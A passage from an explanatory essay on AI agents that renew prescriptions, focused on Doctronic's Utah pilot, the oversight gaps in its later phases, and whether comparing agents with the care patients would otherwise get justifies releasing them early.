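These replies answer the charge that the pilot was dangerous in April, but not the board's main worry about later phases, when no doctor sees most renewals in advance. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before each new phase, but its letter doesn't specify what error rate would stop the pilot or how large the random sample must be. Without a preset limit, officials who support a programme can describe a disappointing result as a reason to collect more data. Verily's validation study shows the value of such a limit, because the company had to report that its agent had failed.

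The FDA could also intervene if, as Bressman argues, Doctronic's service meets the agency's definition of a device. But the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic considers the service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

### The comparison argument

The third argument is that critics compare agents with an attentive doctor whom many patients can't see. It has three premises: without the agent, these patients would get no care or consult an untested chatbot; the agent is safer than either; and most of the people who use it have no better option. If all three hold, each month of delay harms more patients than it protects.

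Prescription renewals are a good case for comparing an AI doctor agent with the care patients would otherwise get. Medical Economics quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment, and may skip doses and have a stroke. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz puts the avoidable cost of missed medication in the US at over $100 billion a year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) applies the same reasoning to health records, comparing the advantages of giving the agent a patient's full record with the often incomplete information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

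That is a fair standard for the renewal itself, but it leaves out the visit. A patient who would have seen a doctor to get her next prescription might also have had her blood pressure taken and her dose changed. The right comparison therefore depends on what each person would otherwise have done:

| Patient | Without the agent | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Has no doctor, and her pills run out tomorrow | Skips doses | No renewal |
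| Has a check-up due before her next renewal | Sees a doctor who may change the dose | An ordinary visit |
| Would ask a general chatbot about her symptoms | Gets its advice | The current version of that chatbot |
| Has chest pain and would call an ambulance | Reaches hospital | The ambulance |

An agent can improve the average result for these patients and still make some of them worse off. In an invented example, 1,000 people have an emergency. Without an agent, 700 would decide alone and 40% of them would stay at home, while 300 would call a nurse who misses 5% of emergencies. That makes 280 + 15 = 295 missed emergencies. If all 1,000 use an agent that misses 7% and follow its advice, the total falls to 70, but misses among the 300 who would have called the nurse rise from 15 to 21. The agent could avoid most of this harm by asking patients whether they have a nurse line and sending those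 who do to it.

Using the agent can also change the alternative it is compared with. If a clinic closes its nurse line because patients now use the app, patients have no alternative, and the agent looks better although it has not improved. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who considers most of Doctronic's medicines low risk, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approval of one use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. A comparison that justified emergency renewals for people without doctors would not justify routine renewals for everyone.

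A standard based on general chatbots also changes, because they improve with each release. A doctor agent that was safer than ChatGPT when its maker locked the configuration may be more dangerous than the current ChatGPT a year later. The maker would have to repeat the comparison on the same cases, and so far few makers have published even one.

The argument for early release is most persuasive for people who have no doctor, but there is less evidence about them than about other patients. The Boston study excluded people who had no computer or whose main language was not English, and none of the tools tested on Medicaid patients' messages was accurate enough to work without a physician. A company that wants to release an agent early because poor or rural patients need it should first test it on those patients, using their own words, and compare it with the care they get now.
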